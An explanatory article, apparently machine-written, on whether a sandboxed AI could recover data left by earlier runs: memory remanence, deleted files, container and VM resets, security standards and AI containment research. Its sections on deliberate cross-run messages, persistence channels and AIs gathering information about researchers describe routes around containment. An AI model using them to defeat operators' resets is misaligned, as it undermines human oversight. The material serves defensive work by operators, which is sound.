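# Could a sandboxed AI recover residue of earlier runs from its hardware?

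## How computers store data, and what deletion and reset leave behind

An AI model acting as an agent usually works on an ordinary server, inside a restricted environment called a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine. Suppose a model writes files, starts programs and fills memory with intermediate results during a run, meaning one episode of work from its start to the reset intended to end it. The operator then resets the machine, and a second run starts on the same hardware, with either the same model or another customer's. Could the second model find anything the first one left, and learn from it what the earlier run did or who operates the machine?

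Residue is any data from the earlier run that is still present after the deletion or reset. Some residue results from remanence, the physical persistence of data in a storage medium after power loss, deletion or erasure. For example, a memory chip may hold most of its contents for a few seconds after losing power. Time or new data gradually destroys what remains, and reading it generally requires control of the machine at a level below ordinary programs. Other residue is a logical leftover, meaning an intact file, log, cache entry or account that the reset did not cover. For example, the first run might write a log to a shared folder that the operator also attaches to the second run. The log does not fade, and any program with permission to open the folder can read it.

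### How each medium holds a bit

A computer's main memory is dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. Each cell stores one bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitor leaks. The memory controller, a circuit in the processor, therefore has every cell recharged, or refreshed, at short intervals. Hassan (2023), in *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, gives the typical time for a full round of refreshes as 64 or 32 milliseconds under the DDR4 standard. A round takes about 8,192 commands, so at one command every 7.8 microseconds it lasts 64 milliseconds. The newer DDR5 standard halves these times to 32 and 16 milliseconds, with the shorter one for hot chips because heat speeds up the leakage.

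DRAM can retain some data for more than a tenth of a second after losing power. The standard refresh interval has to be short enough to protect the leakiest cells at the highest permitted temperature, but retention times vary a lot from cell to cell. Even a partial copy can be useful. The firmware company 3mdeb makes both points in *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024), and concludes that the refresh interval is a poor guide to how fast data decays.

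Static RAM (SRAM) is the fast memory used for cache and registers inside processors. Each cell is a small loop of transistors that stays in one of two states as long as it has power, without needing to be refreshed. The state normally disappears soon after the power is cut.

Solid-state drives use flash memory, which stores data as charge trapped behind an insulating layer, where it can stay for years without power. A drive can write one small page at a time but can erase only a large block of pages at once. So when a computer overwrites part of a file, the drive generally writes the new version to a fresh page and marks the old page invalid. The drive's internal software, the flash translation layer, keeps track of where the data are stored. The invalid data remain in the drive until a process called garbage collection erases them, as Li and Du note in *WAS-Deletion*. A hard disk stores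 bits as patterns of magnetization on a spinning platter, which also need no power, and it generally writes new data for an address directly over the old.

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Most of this memory is DRAM built for high bandwidth, which leaks charge and needs refreshing just as main memory does. GPUs also have SRAM caches, registers and a small scratch memory shared by groups of threads, all closer to the arithmetic units. The operating system manages main memory, but the manufacturer's driver and the GPU's own firmware handle much of what happens on the GPU, so an operating system's guarantee about clearing main memory does not automatically apply to GPU memory.

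### Deleting a file

A file system stores a file's name in a directory and its contents in blocks elsewhere on the drive, with a record that connects the two. Deletion changes the name and the record but does not overwrite the contents. According to *unlink(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the Linux deletion call removes a name. If that was the file's last name and no program has the file open, the system deletes the file and its space becomes "available for reuse". On a half-empty hard disk, the contents can remain in the free blocks for a very long time before another file overwrites them.

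An ordinary program still can't read the old contents. A new file that reuses the old blocks starts out empty, because the file system returns only what programs have since written to that file. To read the old contents, a program has to bypass the file system and read the drive's blocks directly, which operating systems allow only administrators to do.

### When a program ends

Memory is arranged similarly, with a further safeguard. Each program runs in virtual memory, so it uses a private set of addresses. The processor translates these into places in the physical DRAM page by page (a page is usually 4 kilobytes), using tables that the operating system maintains. A program has no address for a page outside its own tables, so it can't read a free page or one that another program is using.

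When the program ends, the operating system discards the tables and marks the pages as free. The old contents stay in those pages until the system overwrites them with zeros, which is called zeroing, before giving them to another program. Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)*, which describes a call that programs use to obtain memory, states that new memory with no file behind it has its contents "initialized to zero". Linux has an option to skip zeroing to save time, but because of the security implications, system builders normally enable it only on embedded devices, where one party controls everything in memory. On an ordinary server, the second run's programs therefore start with blank pages, whatever the first run had stored in them.

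This protection applies when a page passes from one program to another. A program that frees memory and then requests more may well get its own old data back, because the page never left the program. If one long-lived service handles requests from several runs, its memory can hold data from all of them, and only the service's own code keeps each run's data separate.

Zeroing memory only at the handover also leaves the old contents in place until then. In *Shredding Your Garbage*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) measured how long such contents can last. On Linux, their software filled 64 megabytes with 20-byte stamps, each with a serial number and a checksum, then gave the memory back and ended. Windows already zeroed freed pages when idle, so the researchers put the stamps in the operating system's own buffers instead. Once a day the software searched all of physical memory, which ordinary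 programs are not allowed to do. Right after the fill, 2 to 4 megabytes of stamps remained on the three machines. After 14 days the figure was between 23 kilobytes and 3 megabytes, and the machine with the least still had about 7 kilobytes after 28 days. Most of these remaining stamps were in unused space at the ends of pages, because the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, divides some pages into equal blocks that don't quite fill the page, and nothing writes to the space left over.

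Those machines had a gigabyte of memory or less and ran 2005 software, so the durations are weak evidence about a present-day server, but the mechanism still exists. *add init_on_alloc/init_on_free boot options* (Potapenko, 2019) proposed an option for Linux to zero memory when it is released. The option was off by default, though Potapenko expected Android and Chrome OS to turn it on. A system without it leaves freed pages unchanged until something reuses them.

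The known fix is to zero memory soon after it is freed, and the debate has been over how much this slows the computer. Chow and colleagues built it into Linux and saw the time for a large compilation job rise from 183 to 185 seconds, about 1%. Potapenko measured a slowdown of 8.38% on a similar job. Chow's 2005 version could delay zeroing for up to five seconds and skipped pages that new data was about to fill, which may explain part of the difference. Potapenko's patch also offers the option of zeroing memory when it is allocated. This made no measurable difference to the compilation time, but it doesn't shorten the time that old data stays in freed memory.

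### Discarding a container or a virtual machine

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. It has no kernel of its own. When an operator discards the container, its programs end, and the operating system releases their memory and zeroes it later.

Its files are another matter. Docker's *Storage*, part of the documentation of a widely used container system, describes several places where they can go:

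- By default, new files go to a writable layer on top of a read-only image. The layer disappears with the container, and the next container starts from the clean image. On the host's drive this amounts to an ordinary file deletion, so the contents can remain in free blocks.
- Files in an in-memory folder never reach the drive through that folder. They are lost when the container stops.
- A volume is storage that Docker keeps on the host, and it retains its data after the container is gone.
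- A bind mount opens one of the host's own folders to the container. Whatever a run writes there is simply a file on the host.

Volumes and bind mounts are designed to keep data after a container is removed. If an operator attaches the same volume to the next run, that run can read everything the last run wrote there, intact and without any forensic skill.

A virtual machine has its own operating system. The hypervisor, a program on the host, gives it a share of the physical memory and one or more virtual disks. Each virtual disk is a range of blocks that the virtual machine treats as a drive. An administrator inside the virtual machine can read every block of its virtual disks and every page of memory the hypervisor has assigned to it, but nothing else. If that memory last belonged to another tenant, meaning another customer who uses the same hardware at the same time or in turn, what the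 administrator finds there depends on how the host clears memory between tenants.

When a customer stops or terminates a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud, the hypervisor sets its memory to zero before a new machine receives it, according to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Data on local flash drives are always encrypted, and AWS destroys the keys when the machine stops. This method, called cryptographic erase, leaves the scrambled data in place. It is a form of sanitization, which means making recovery infeasible for a stated level of effort. *VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown* explains that Ghaf, a hardened virtualization platform, zeroes the memory of a closed virtual machine when it is released and again when it is next allocated. The providers' descriptions of their own systems are weaker evidence than tests would be.

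Disks that a customer rents over the network follow different rules. According to AWS's *Features and benefits of Amazon EBS volumes*, terminating a virtual machine deletes its root disk by default but keeps any additional disks that were attached at launch, along with their data. When a customer deletes a disk, AWS overwrites the physical blocks with zeros or pseudorandom data before reusing them in a new disk. Customers can also make new disks from snapshots, which are backup copies, and each new disk starts as an exact copy of the original at the time of the snapshot. The overwriting protects tenants from one another, but it does much less for an operator who starts one run after another in the same account, because the extra disks and snapshots from the first run are still there and the operator decides whether the second run gets them.

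Restarting a virtual machine can leave more data behind than destroying it. An Amazon patent, *Secure virtual machine memory allocation management via dedicated memory pools*, describes skipping the memory wipe as unnecessary when a rebooting machine will get its own memory back. The patent doesn't prove that anyone uses this method, but it makes sense as engineering. If it is used, a reset by reboot would leave the old memory contents in place.

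### Warm reboot and power cycle

Restarting a physical machine affects its memory but not the files on its drives. In a warm reboot, the memory stays powered. The firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, runs first and overwrites some of the memory, and then the operating system loads and overwrites more. The rest keeps its contents unless the firmware deliberately clears it.

Chow and colleagues discovered this by accident when some of their stamps reappeared after restarts. On the machines they then tested, a warm reboot left most of the memory uncleared. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), however, firmware clears error-correcting memory (a type common in servers) at start-up, and some firmware clears ordinary memory too. Where old contents do survive, the new operating system still treats those pages as free and zeroes each one before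 giving it to a program, so only software that can read physical memory directly would find the old data.

A power cycle turns the power off and on again. While the power is off, refreshing stops and the charge drains away. 3mdeb measured how quickly data decays this way on two computers, a desktop with DDR4 memory and a laptop with DDR5, in a room at about 20 °C. The engineers filled the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, cut the power, restored it after a set interval and counted the changed bits. They needed physical control of the power supply and a test program that ran without an operating system. For random data, the share of changed bits, called the bit error ratio, levels off at 50%, where the memory holds no information about the original pattern.

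| Time without power (DDR4 desktop) | Bit error ratio |
|---|---|
| As short as possible | 0.08% |
| 10 seconds | 6.32% |
| 30 seconds | 23.39% |
| 60 seconds | 46.22% |
| 120 seconds | 49.51% |

Turning the desktop off and quickly on again left its memory almost intact. The laptop's best result, from a power cut too short to time with a stopwatch, was already 36.06%, and within a second everything was lost. 3mdeb ran further tests, and its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reported no practical difference in decay between DDR4 and DDR5, so the newer memory standard doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two machines. It also reported no practical difference between an orderly shutdown and a sudden loss of power. A laptop's battery doesn't make the data last longer once the machine is off. In suspend mode, however, the memory is still being refreshed, so nothing decays.

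The simplest remedy for that desktop is to leave it off for a few minutes. Encryption makes the wait unnecessary. On servers with Amazon's Graviton processors, from the second generation on, AWS encrypts the memory and destroys the keys whenever the host reboots or powers down, so any data left in the chips is unreadable.

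## What must be true for a sandboxed model to learn from residue

Old data on a machine reveals nothing until a later run can read it and make sense of it. For a sandboxed model to learn about an earlier run or its operator from residue, five conditions have to hold together:

1. A trace of the earlier run survives the reset.
2. The model's access level, meaning what it can do on the machine, reaches the trace.
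3. Enough of the trace's bits are intact to make it legible.
4. The model can tell which run or which operator the trace came from.
5. The trace contains something that the model can't get more easily elsewhere.

An operator only has to make one of the five conditions fail for a given trace, but the conditions aren't independent. A log in a shared folder will usually meet the first four together, while charge draining from a memory chip tends to fail several together. Estimating the five probabilities separately and multiplying them would make the log look much safer than it is.

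### Whether anything survives

People who build tests for AI agents could object that their resets already rule out the first condition. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, each of 9,600 episodes began in a fresh container made from a verified image. A separate configuration directory kept conversation state, cached context and file changes from carrying over. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a similar setup for testing whether agents' sycophancy persists through the files they save. Every run starts from the same frozen baseline, and no state may pass between runs.

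These are descriptions of how a reset should affect the files and settings that programs see. The contents of a discarded container can still remain in free blocks on the host's drive. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) derives a guarantee that nothing passes between runs through an agent's working memory, but it explicitly assumes that the reset is "correctly implemented and verifiable", which only a test of the actual machine can establish.

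A clean image can also contain information the agent shouldn't have. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers for SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark in which agents work on real software projects, can retain project history from after the point where the task begins. An agent can read that history with ordinary commands and may find the solution in it. Because the history is part of the image rather than residue from an earlier run, a perfect reset would restore it.

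### What each access level can reach

| Access level | What the reader can do | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Receive text and return text | Whatever the surrounding software puts into its input | Files, memory and devices |
| Ordinary code | Run programs as an ordinary user of a container or virtual machine | Its own memory and any file its account may open | Free disk blocks and other programs' memory |
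| Administrator of a virtual machine | Control the operating system inside the virtual machine | Every block of its virtual disks, deleted files included, and all memory assigned to it | The host, other virtual machines and the physical flash pages under a virtual disk |
| Direct device access | Control a real drive, a GPU or a whole machine through software | Everything the device returns on request and, on a whole machine, most physical memory | Data that the device's firmware doesn't expose, such as invalid flash pages |
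| Physical access | Handle the hardware and its power supply | With the right equipment, the contents of the chips themselves | Data that has decayed, or encrypted data without its key |

A model that only exchanges text cannot run instructions that read memory. Its GPUs' memory may well hold old data, but the operator's software determines which addresses the GPUs read. If the model writes a request to see the rest of the memory, it only produces more text and does not change which addresses are read.

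*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), an early paper on how to confine an advanced AI for testing, raises an objection to this. It points out that a flaw in the software of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, might in principle let the AI's computations trigger the execution of code. The paper adds that it isn't obvious how an AGI could gain that ability. A system that gained it would no longer have text-only access.

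More likely, the surrounding software would supply the residue. A memory feature might add notes from earlier conversations to the input, or a caching fault might return another customer's text. The model would then receive old data without searching for it, and the fix would be to correct the software that assembles the input.

Coding agents usually have at least the second level, ordinary code. At that level, the operating system's zeroing of pages and the file system's bookkeeping block most residue, which is the best reason to doubt that the second condition holds. They don't block logical leftovers. GPU memory is a separate question because programs get it through the manufacturer's driver. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that GPUs share memory with the host but lack the protection mechanisms of ordinary processors. Their warning is a reason to test GPUs, but it is too old to be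 evidence about current ones.

Some operators also make an agent the administrator of its own virtual machine, for example to let it install software. The agent may then be able to recover files deleted in earlier runs if the operator reuses the virtual disk. Using a new, blank disk for each run prevents this. An administrator inside a container normally has less power because the host's kernel still controls the devices, although an operator can lift those limits.

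Tests that rely on physical access provide little evidence about what a model running code could do. 3mdeb's tests, for example, needed control of the power supply, which a program in a container doesn't have. Their results show that bits persist, which is relevant to the first condition but hardly to the second. A negative result is more useful to an operator, because if someone with physical access to the chips recovers nothing, a program with less access won't either, as long as the reset is of the same kind. 3mdeb found near-total loss after two minutes without power, which is reassuring about a long power cycle but not about a warm reboot.

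### Reading a damaged trace and knowing whose it is

How much damage a trace can take depends on its format. 3mdeb's best result was a bit error ratio of 0.08%, or about six wrong bits in 1,000 bytes of memory. Plain text with about six wrong characters per thousand is still easy to read. In a compressed file, a single wrong bit can garble much of what follows. An encrypted file is useless without its key even if every bit is right.

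Plain text doesn't last long either. A character commonly takes eight bits, so if each bit had an error independently with probability *p*, a character would survive with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. At the desktop's error rate of 6.32% after ten seconds without power, 59% of characters would be correct. At the 23.39% measured after thirty seconds, 12% would be. These figures are only rough because memory cells differ in how fast they leak.

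Language models are good at repairing damaged text, but this doesn't necessarily relax the third condition, because they fill gaps with what is likely. The details worth having, such as a password or a person's name, often can't be inferred from context, so a model may produce a fluent reconstruction that gets them wrong. Deleted files on a drive pose a different problem. Their bits are usually correct, but a reader may find only fragments and not know which file they came from.

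A model that treats every fragment as a fact about its operator will make mistakes, because even a legible fragment may not show where it came from. It could date from when the image was built, from another tenant or from earlier in the same run. It could also be bait. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggests that research on honeypots, the decoys security teams use to detect intruders, would help in designing fake escape paths for an AI.

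Whole files are easier to attribute because they have names, dates and owners. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, an agent that found folders of such files described them as the product of a previous run. A model can use a trace without knowing its source. The answer to a test question, for example, is just as useful without a label. Attribution matters when the model draws conclusions about who ran what.

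### Easier sources

The fifth condition may be the hardest to meet. A model's instructions, account names and documentation can already identify the operator, and solutions to public benchmarks are often online. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of web research agents, gives examples of agents reaching earlier agents' solution traces during an evaluation. A model that can search the web or open a project's history has little reason to search a disk's free blocks.

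Residue might be a model's only source of information that the operator has withheld, such as how a test is scored, a password for an internal service, or a record of what an earlier run tried before the operator stopped it. Residue therefore matters most when the operator has carefully closed off every other source. An operator that careful is also more likely to have reset the hardware properly, so the worrying case is an operator who filters the model's inputs closely but reuses its disks without properly resetting them.

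### Messages left on purpose

The traces discussed so far are accidental. An earlier run might also leave a message on purpose, which would need far less interpretation. The writer can remove the obstacles of legibility, attribution and usefulness by using plain language, explaining who wrote the message and why, and including only what a reader would need. The message still has to survive the reset somewhere the later run can reach and happens to look.

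Lampson described an early version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service program, which may secretly pass it on to the program's owner. The program can keep the data until the owner next calls it, or write the data to a permanent file that the owner collects later. Lampson concluded that a confined program must be "memoryless", or unable to preserve information from one call to the next. He thought that blocking the misuse of storage was fairly straightforward once the system's designers knew about it, and that the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage in the system.

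Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, attempted such a list for a commercial coding agent. The agent listed the 143 tools available to it in one session and sorted their effects into ten classes. By its classification, six classes leave something behind that survives a full reset:

- committing changes to a code repository
- changing an external service
- publishing
- sending a message
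- scheduling a future session
- starting another agent

Between them, 66 of the tools have such effects. The six exclude writing a file inside the sandbox because the agent judged that such files last only for the session.

All six are logical leftovers, and none involves remanence. The inventory is weak evidence about any particular product, because the agent classified the tools from their descriptions, nobody tested a reset, and the list ignores the permission system that can block individual calls. Takashita also reports that removing the network tools closes none of the six channels. That result depends partly on how the agent labelled the tools, since a machine with no network connection couldn't change an external service. The repository is a more convincing example, because whatever the last run committed is still there if the operator gives the next run the same repository.

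The remedy is to decide which of these channels the next run needs, and to withhold or restore the rest. Takashita notes that this also restricts the agent's useful work, which relies on the same channels.

### What security standards require

Computer security has for decades had rules about data left by a previous user. Early break-in tests, from about 1969 to 1973, showed that shared computers typically didn't clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, so the next user to get that memory also got its contents. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, a US government guideline, traces the requirement called object reuse to this observation. Often the second user saw the data by accident, but a curious or malicious user could search for it, which the guide compares to rummaging through the trash.

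The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense adopted as a standard in December 1985, include rules for reusing storage objects, such as pages of memory or disk blocks. Before a system assigns a storage object to a new user or program, it must revoke all authorizations to the information inside. The new user or program must not be able to obtain anything that a previous one produced, even in encrypted form.

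Designers can meet the rule by clearing storage when a program releases it or when the system reassigns it. If clearing waits until reassignment, the system has to protect the free storage in the meantime. Designers can also leave the old data in place and let the new holder read only what it has written. According to the guide, designers commonly forget registers that are new to a product or seldom used, such as those of a floating-point coprocessor, a separate chip for arithmetic. A GPU is a much larger addition of the same sort, so it is a natural place to look for the same mistake.

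Object reuse protects against someone who logs on as a user and browses, which is roughly what a model can do with ordinary code. The guide leaves physical attacks on the medium to a separate guideline. The rule covers only storage returned to the system. An undeleted file is still in use, so if two runs share an account, the second can open the first one's files even on a fully compliant system.

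The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, keeps this idea under the name residual information protection. In the full version, the previous contents of a resource must become unavailable to all objects when the system allocates or releases the resource. In the subset version, the protection covers only the objects that the developer lists, so the value of a certificate depends on what the list includes.

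Neither version requires the data to disappear while the storage is unused. A separate Common Criteria requirement, information retention control, comes closer to what an operator wants from a reset. The product must delete specified data "irreversibly and untraceably" soon after the operation that needed it ends, whether or not anyone else ever receives the storage. But the developer again specifies which data and operations the requirement covers.

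US federal guidance is narrower. In the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, SC-4 keeps previous users' information from reaching current users through shared resources. The text in CSF Tools' *SC-4* excludes remanence, which it defines as what remains of data that "has been nominally deleted". *NIST SP 800-171 Comment* (2023), a public submission to the institute, argues that this exclusion makes the control contradict itself, because the control was originally about leftover data. Either way, compliance with SC-4 doesn't prove that deleted data is gone.

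### Resets in the literature on AI containment

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways to control an "oracle", an AI that acts only by answering questions. Takashita cites the paper as one source for the idea of resetting the box. Such an oracle has text-only access, so it couldn't search the hardware itself. Resetting it mainly means clearing what the system retains from earlier conversations.

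Babcock and colleagues' 2016 paper briefly mentions hardware residue in a list of requirements for an AGI container. It says the container should prevent the AI from "reading deleted files from a disk's free space" and from storing information that persists between tests. After a test, the operator should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state. The AI should therefore never have device access that would let it rewrite firmware, since altered firmware could survive any deletion of files. Experiments that share hardware, at the same time or in turn, should not be able to communicate.

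One reason for these requirements is that the researchers expected many AI systems to try to pass their tests, and to seek control of the test environment to gain information and leverage. Another is reproducibility. A developer should be able to rerun the system on the same inputs and get the same result, and residue acts as an extra, unrecorded input. The paper also calls for trustworthy log files, which are difficult to keep in practice because they have to outlast the reset and be stored where the next run can't read them.

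The 2017 guidelines cover what an AI might learn from one run to the next, though they don't discuss deleted or leftover data. They list preventing it from "accumulating information about its researchers between runs" as a possible mid-level measure, more burdensome than ordinary sandboxes but less so than measures that would severely slow development. The worry is that personal details about the researchers, or manuals for the AI's own software and hardware, would help it invent attacks. Disconnecting the machine from the internet isn't enough, because that doesn't prevent modification of the hardware or persistence in it.

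Babcock and colleagues argue that hiding information from an AI under test is more feasible than keeping secrets in ordinary deployed software, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. Residue is an exception to that premise, because the researchers never chose to provide it and may not know it is there.

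## Laboratory measurements of memory after power loss or reboot

Engineers have known since the 1970s that DRAM can hold data without power. In a 1978 experiment, a chip cooled with liquid nitrogen kept all its data for a week without being refreshed. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that a computer's memory keeps data for longer after the machine is switched off than most security experts had assumed. Most later measurements follow its design.

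### Seconds at room temperature, hours in the cold

The researchers tested six computers built between 1999 and 2007, with the same pattern-and-power-cut method that 3mdeb later used. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the fastest machine lost everything in about 2.5 seconds. The slowest took an average of 35 seconds according to the 2008 paper, but more than a minute according to a shorter version that Halderman and colleagues published in 2009. The longer time fits their data better, because one machine had an error rate of 41% after 60 seconds, still short of total loss. On every machine the decay started slowly, sped up and then levelled off.

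Cooling reduced the number of wrong bits by several orders of magnitude. With the chips at about −50 °C, typically fewer than 1% of bits decayed in ten minutes. One machine that lost everything in ten minutes at its operating temperature had only 0.000036% of its bits wrong after ten minutes at about −50 °C. Another test kept a module in liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, for an hour after it was removed from the computer. Afterward, 14,000 bits in a megabyte were wrong, or 0.17%.

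The errors followed a pattern. A DRAM cell that loses its charge settles into a ground state, which is zero in some blocks of the chip and one in others, depending on the wiring. Typically, only about 0.05% of cells flipped away from their ground state. At a given temperature, each cell also took about the same time to decay in every trial, so someone who had studied a particular chip could predict which bits would decay first.

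All of this required physical access. The researchers either restarted the machine with a tiny program of their own instead of the usual operating system, or moved the memory modules to another computer. They recovered the encryption keys used by several popular disk encryption products. They proposed several safeguards but knew of no simple one that would stop every version of the attack.

Decay stops when the power returns, because the memory controller immediately starts refreshing whatever values the cells then hold. A server that is off for one second and then takes ten minutes to start has therefore had only one second of decay.

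### Twelve recent modules

Halderman and colleagues noticed that newer memory tended to decay faster, and attributed this to denser chips. They weren't sure the trend would last, since manufacturers also want long retention to save power. 3mdeb's 2024 tests covered one DDR4 and one DDR5 module, too few to show how current memory typically behaves.

3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* extended the tests in early 2025 to 12 modules, three in each of four computers. The engineers switched each machine off either by an orderly shutdown or by cutting the power, which made 24 combinations of module and shutdown method. They had already tested two of these in 2024. The room was at 18 to 19 °C for the new tests, and the engineers treated a bit error ratio of 49.5% as total loss.

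The first figure in each cell of the table is the bit error ratio when the engineers restored power as quickly as they could. If the module hadn't already passed the threshold for total loss and they continued the series, a second figure shows when it did.

| Computer | Module | Orderly shutdown | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 laptop | Apacer, 4 GB | 19.46%; 49.71% after 5 s | 8.05%; 49.93% after 3 s |
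| DDR4 laptop | Apacer, larger | 23.99%; 49.76% after 7 s | 48.39% |
| DDR4 laptop | Tigo | 50.01% | 50.01% |
| DDR5 laptop | W-NM56S508G | 15.46%; 49.83% after 1 s | 49.72% |
| DDR5 laptop | W-NM56S516G | 31.35%; 49.80% after 4 s | 42.89%; 49.81% after 1 s |
| DDR5 laptop | Samsung | 38.13%; 50.00% after 1 s | 49.99% |
| DDR4 desktop | Kingston, 4 GB | 0.13%; 49.51% after 120 s | 0.08%; 49.51% after 120 s |
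| DDR4 desktop | Kingston, 8 GB | 49.49%; 49.90% after 1 s | 50.00% |
| DDR4 desktop | G.Skill, 4 GB | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| DDR5 desktop | Three modules | 49.98% to 50.00% | 50.00% |

Six of the twelve modules kept essentially no data even after the shortest interruption. Five others kept some data for a few seconds at most. 3mdeb concluded that most of the modules wouldn't hold enough useful data to recover after about three seconds.

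The exception is the 4 GB Kingston module from the 2024 desktop test, which again held some data for up to two minutes. The 8 GB module from the same product family lost everything almost at once, so an operator can't predict from the brand or memory standard how long a module will hold data. 3mdeb therefore advises anyone who hasn't tested their own hardware to wait two minutes, although less than ten seconds is enough for most modules.

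The engineers ran each series only once, and some of the figures are unstable. The interval described as "as quickly as possible" depends on how fast a person can reconnect a cable. In 2024, repeated attempts on the DDR5 laptop gave error ratios of 36.06%, 39.28% and 41.04%, while all the others were close to 50%. The 4 GB Kingston module had an error ratio of 5.78% twenty seconds after an orderly shutdown but 13.63% twenty seconds after a power cut. Timing may explain part of that gap, because the desktop's power supply stores some charge, and 3mdeb noted that the power light took about five seconds to come on again. The tests are good evidence that most modules lose their data within seconds, but they aren't precise enough to rank two modules that differ by a second or two.

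Data scrambling could also explain the desktop DDR5 result. 3mdeb turned off the machine's memory encryption for these tests, since encrypted data would have looked like noise. But many memory controllers also scramble data, partly to avoid electrical interference, and may use a new key each time the machine starts. That would produce readings of 50% even if the cells had kept all their charge. The DDR4 desktop can't have been changing keys this way, because the data in its 4 GB Kingston module came back almost intact. No module on the DDR5 desktop returned its data that well, so nothing was readable on that machine, but the test doesn't show whether scrambling was the reason.

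Temperature also affects how long memory keeps its contents. 3mdeb's engineers first tried the measurements in an office that reached 24 °C, but they couldn't get any reasonable data from the laptop, so they moved to an air-conditioned lab. Memory in a busy server is usually warmer than either room and should lose its contents faster.

### What an error ratio leaves for a reader

A bit error ratio doesn't directly show how much a reader can still learn. Information theory offers a way to convert it. If each bit has flipped with probability *p*, a reader's uncertainty about whether a particular bit is wrong is the entropy

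H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the information left per stored bit is 1 − H(*p*). This equals 1 when no bits have flipped and 0 when half have. If every bit had flipped, it would be 1 again, because the reader could simply reverse them all. That is why 50% is the worst case rather than 100%.

The table applies the formula to the 4 GB Kingston module after an orderly shutdown. The last column gives the chance that all eight bits of a text character are right.

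| Time without power | Bit error ratio | Information left per bit | Chance that a character is intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | 0.13% | 0.99 | 99% |
| 20 seconds | 5.78% | 0.68 | 62% |
| 80 seconds | 47.52% | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| 120 seconds | 49.51% | 0.00007 | 0.4% |

After 20 seconds, only about one bit in 17 is wrong, but nearly a third of the information is lost, because whoever reads the memory can't tell which bits are wrong and so can't be sure of the correct ones either. After 120 seconds, the chance that a character is intact is 0.4%, about the same as the chance of randomly guessing one of the 256 possible values of an eight-bit character.

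The calculation assumes that the original data is random, that bits flip independently, and that a zero is as likely to turn into a one as the reverse. The ground states described by Halderman and colleagues violate the last assumption. If every error were a change to a known ground state, any bit read in the opposite state would be correct, and the same error ratios would leave 0.73 bits of information per stored bit after 20 seconds, 0.025 after 80 and 0.005 after 120. The simple formula therefore understates what someone who knew the chip's ground states could learn, especially at the later times, but even that person would learn very little after two minutes.

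Text becomes illegible long before this. When 3mdeb simulated errors in the "quick brown fox" sentence, it was already becoming unintelligible at a bit error ratio of 10%. Changing one bit of the letter "p" can turn it into "P", "x", "t", "r", "q" or "0", and a reader can't see that the new character is only one bit off. Each letter also carries its own part of the meaning, so a reader can infer a wrong letter from its neighbours only if the context makes it clear.

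An uncompressed image can stay recognizable with more errors. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and the eye averages over them, so even many wrong pixels look like grain over a shape that is still visible. In 3mdeb's simulation, a teapot was recognizable at an error ratio of 30%, and some edges were visible at 40%. With real decay, Halderman and colleagues still found traces of a picture five minutes after they cut the power to their oldest machine, although in a separate test that machine's error rate had reached about 50% by five minutes.

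3mdeb's simulation added no errors to the part of the file that records the image's size and format. Errors there would probably prevent a viewer from opening the image. However, programs generally decompress and decrypt files before working on them, so data in memory often tolerates errors better than the same data on a disk.

### Why server memory gave no usable result

These tests used ordinary laptop and desktop memory modules. Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, which stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data so that the memory controller can detect errors. When such a machine starts, the check bits don't match the data. Reading the memory in that state would make the controller report errors and stop the machine, so the firmware first overwrites all of it with a fixed pattern, usually zeros.

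3mdeb ran its test on a Supermicro server board. About half the bits had changed, as they would after complete decay, but every change was from one to zero. The test pattern was about half ones, so overwriting it with zeros would produce this result. Since the result reflects what the firmware did, it can't be used to estimate how long the chips can hold a charge.

Halderman and colleagues had seen the same overwriting in 2008, mainly on high-end desktops and servers, and found no setting to turn it off. The chips can retain data like any others, so someone who moved them to a computer that doesn't clear its memory might still be able to read it. A program on the original server couldn't read the data, because the firmware overwrites the memory before any other software loads.

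Clearing memory in firmware helps only when the physical machine restarts. The host's firmware doesn't run when a container or virtual machine ends, so protection depends on the operating system or hypervisor zeroing the memory.

### Warm reboots

Memory normally continues to be refreshed during a warm reboot, so it undergoes little or no decay, and what remains depends on how much the firmware and software overwrite. In the 2009 version of their paper, Halderman and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker: an orderly restart preserves the memory but gives software a chance to wipe it first, while a sudden power cut prevents wiping but causes some decay. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025) likewise notes that programs that clear memory at shutdown don't run if the machine stops abruptly.

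Latzo, Hantke and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware*, measured how much of a computer's memory a restart overwrites. They had built a tool into the firmware to help investigators copy the memory after a security incident. They tested a virtual machine running Linux with 2 gigabytes of memory. They paused it and copied the memory, reset it into the firmware without loading an operating system, and copied the memory again. Only 1.2% of the contents, about 25 megabytes, had changed. The changes were near the lower and upper ends of the memory, with none in the middle. Running the forensic tool raised the total to no more than 1.6%.

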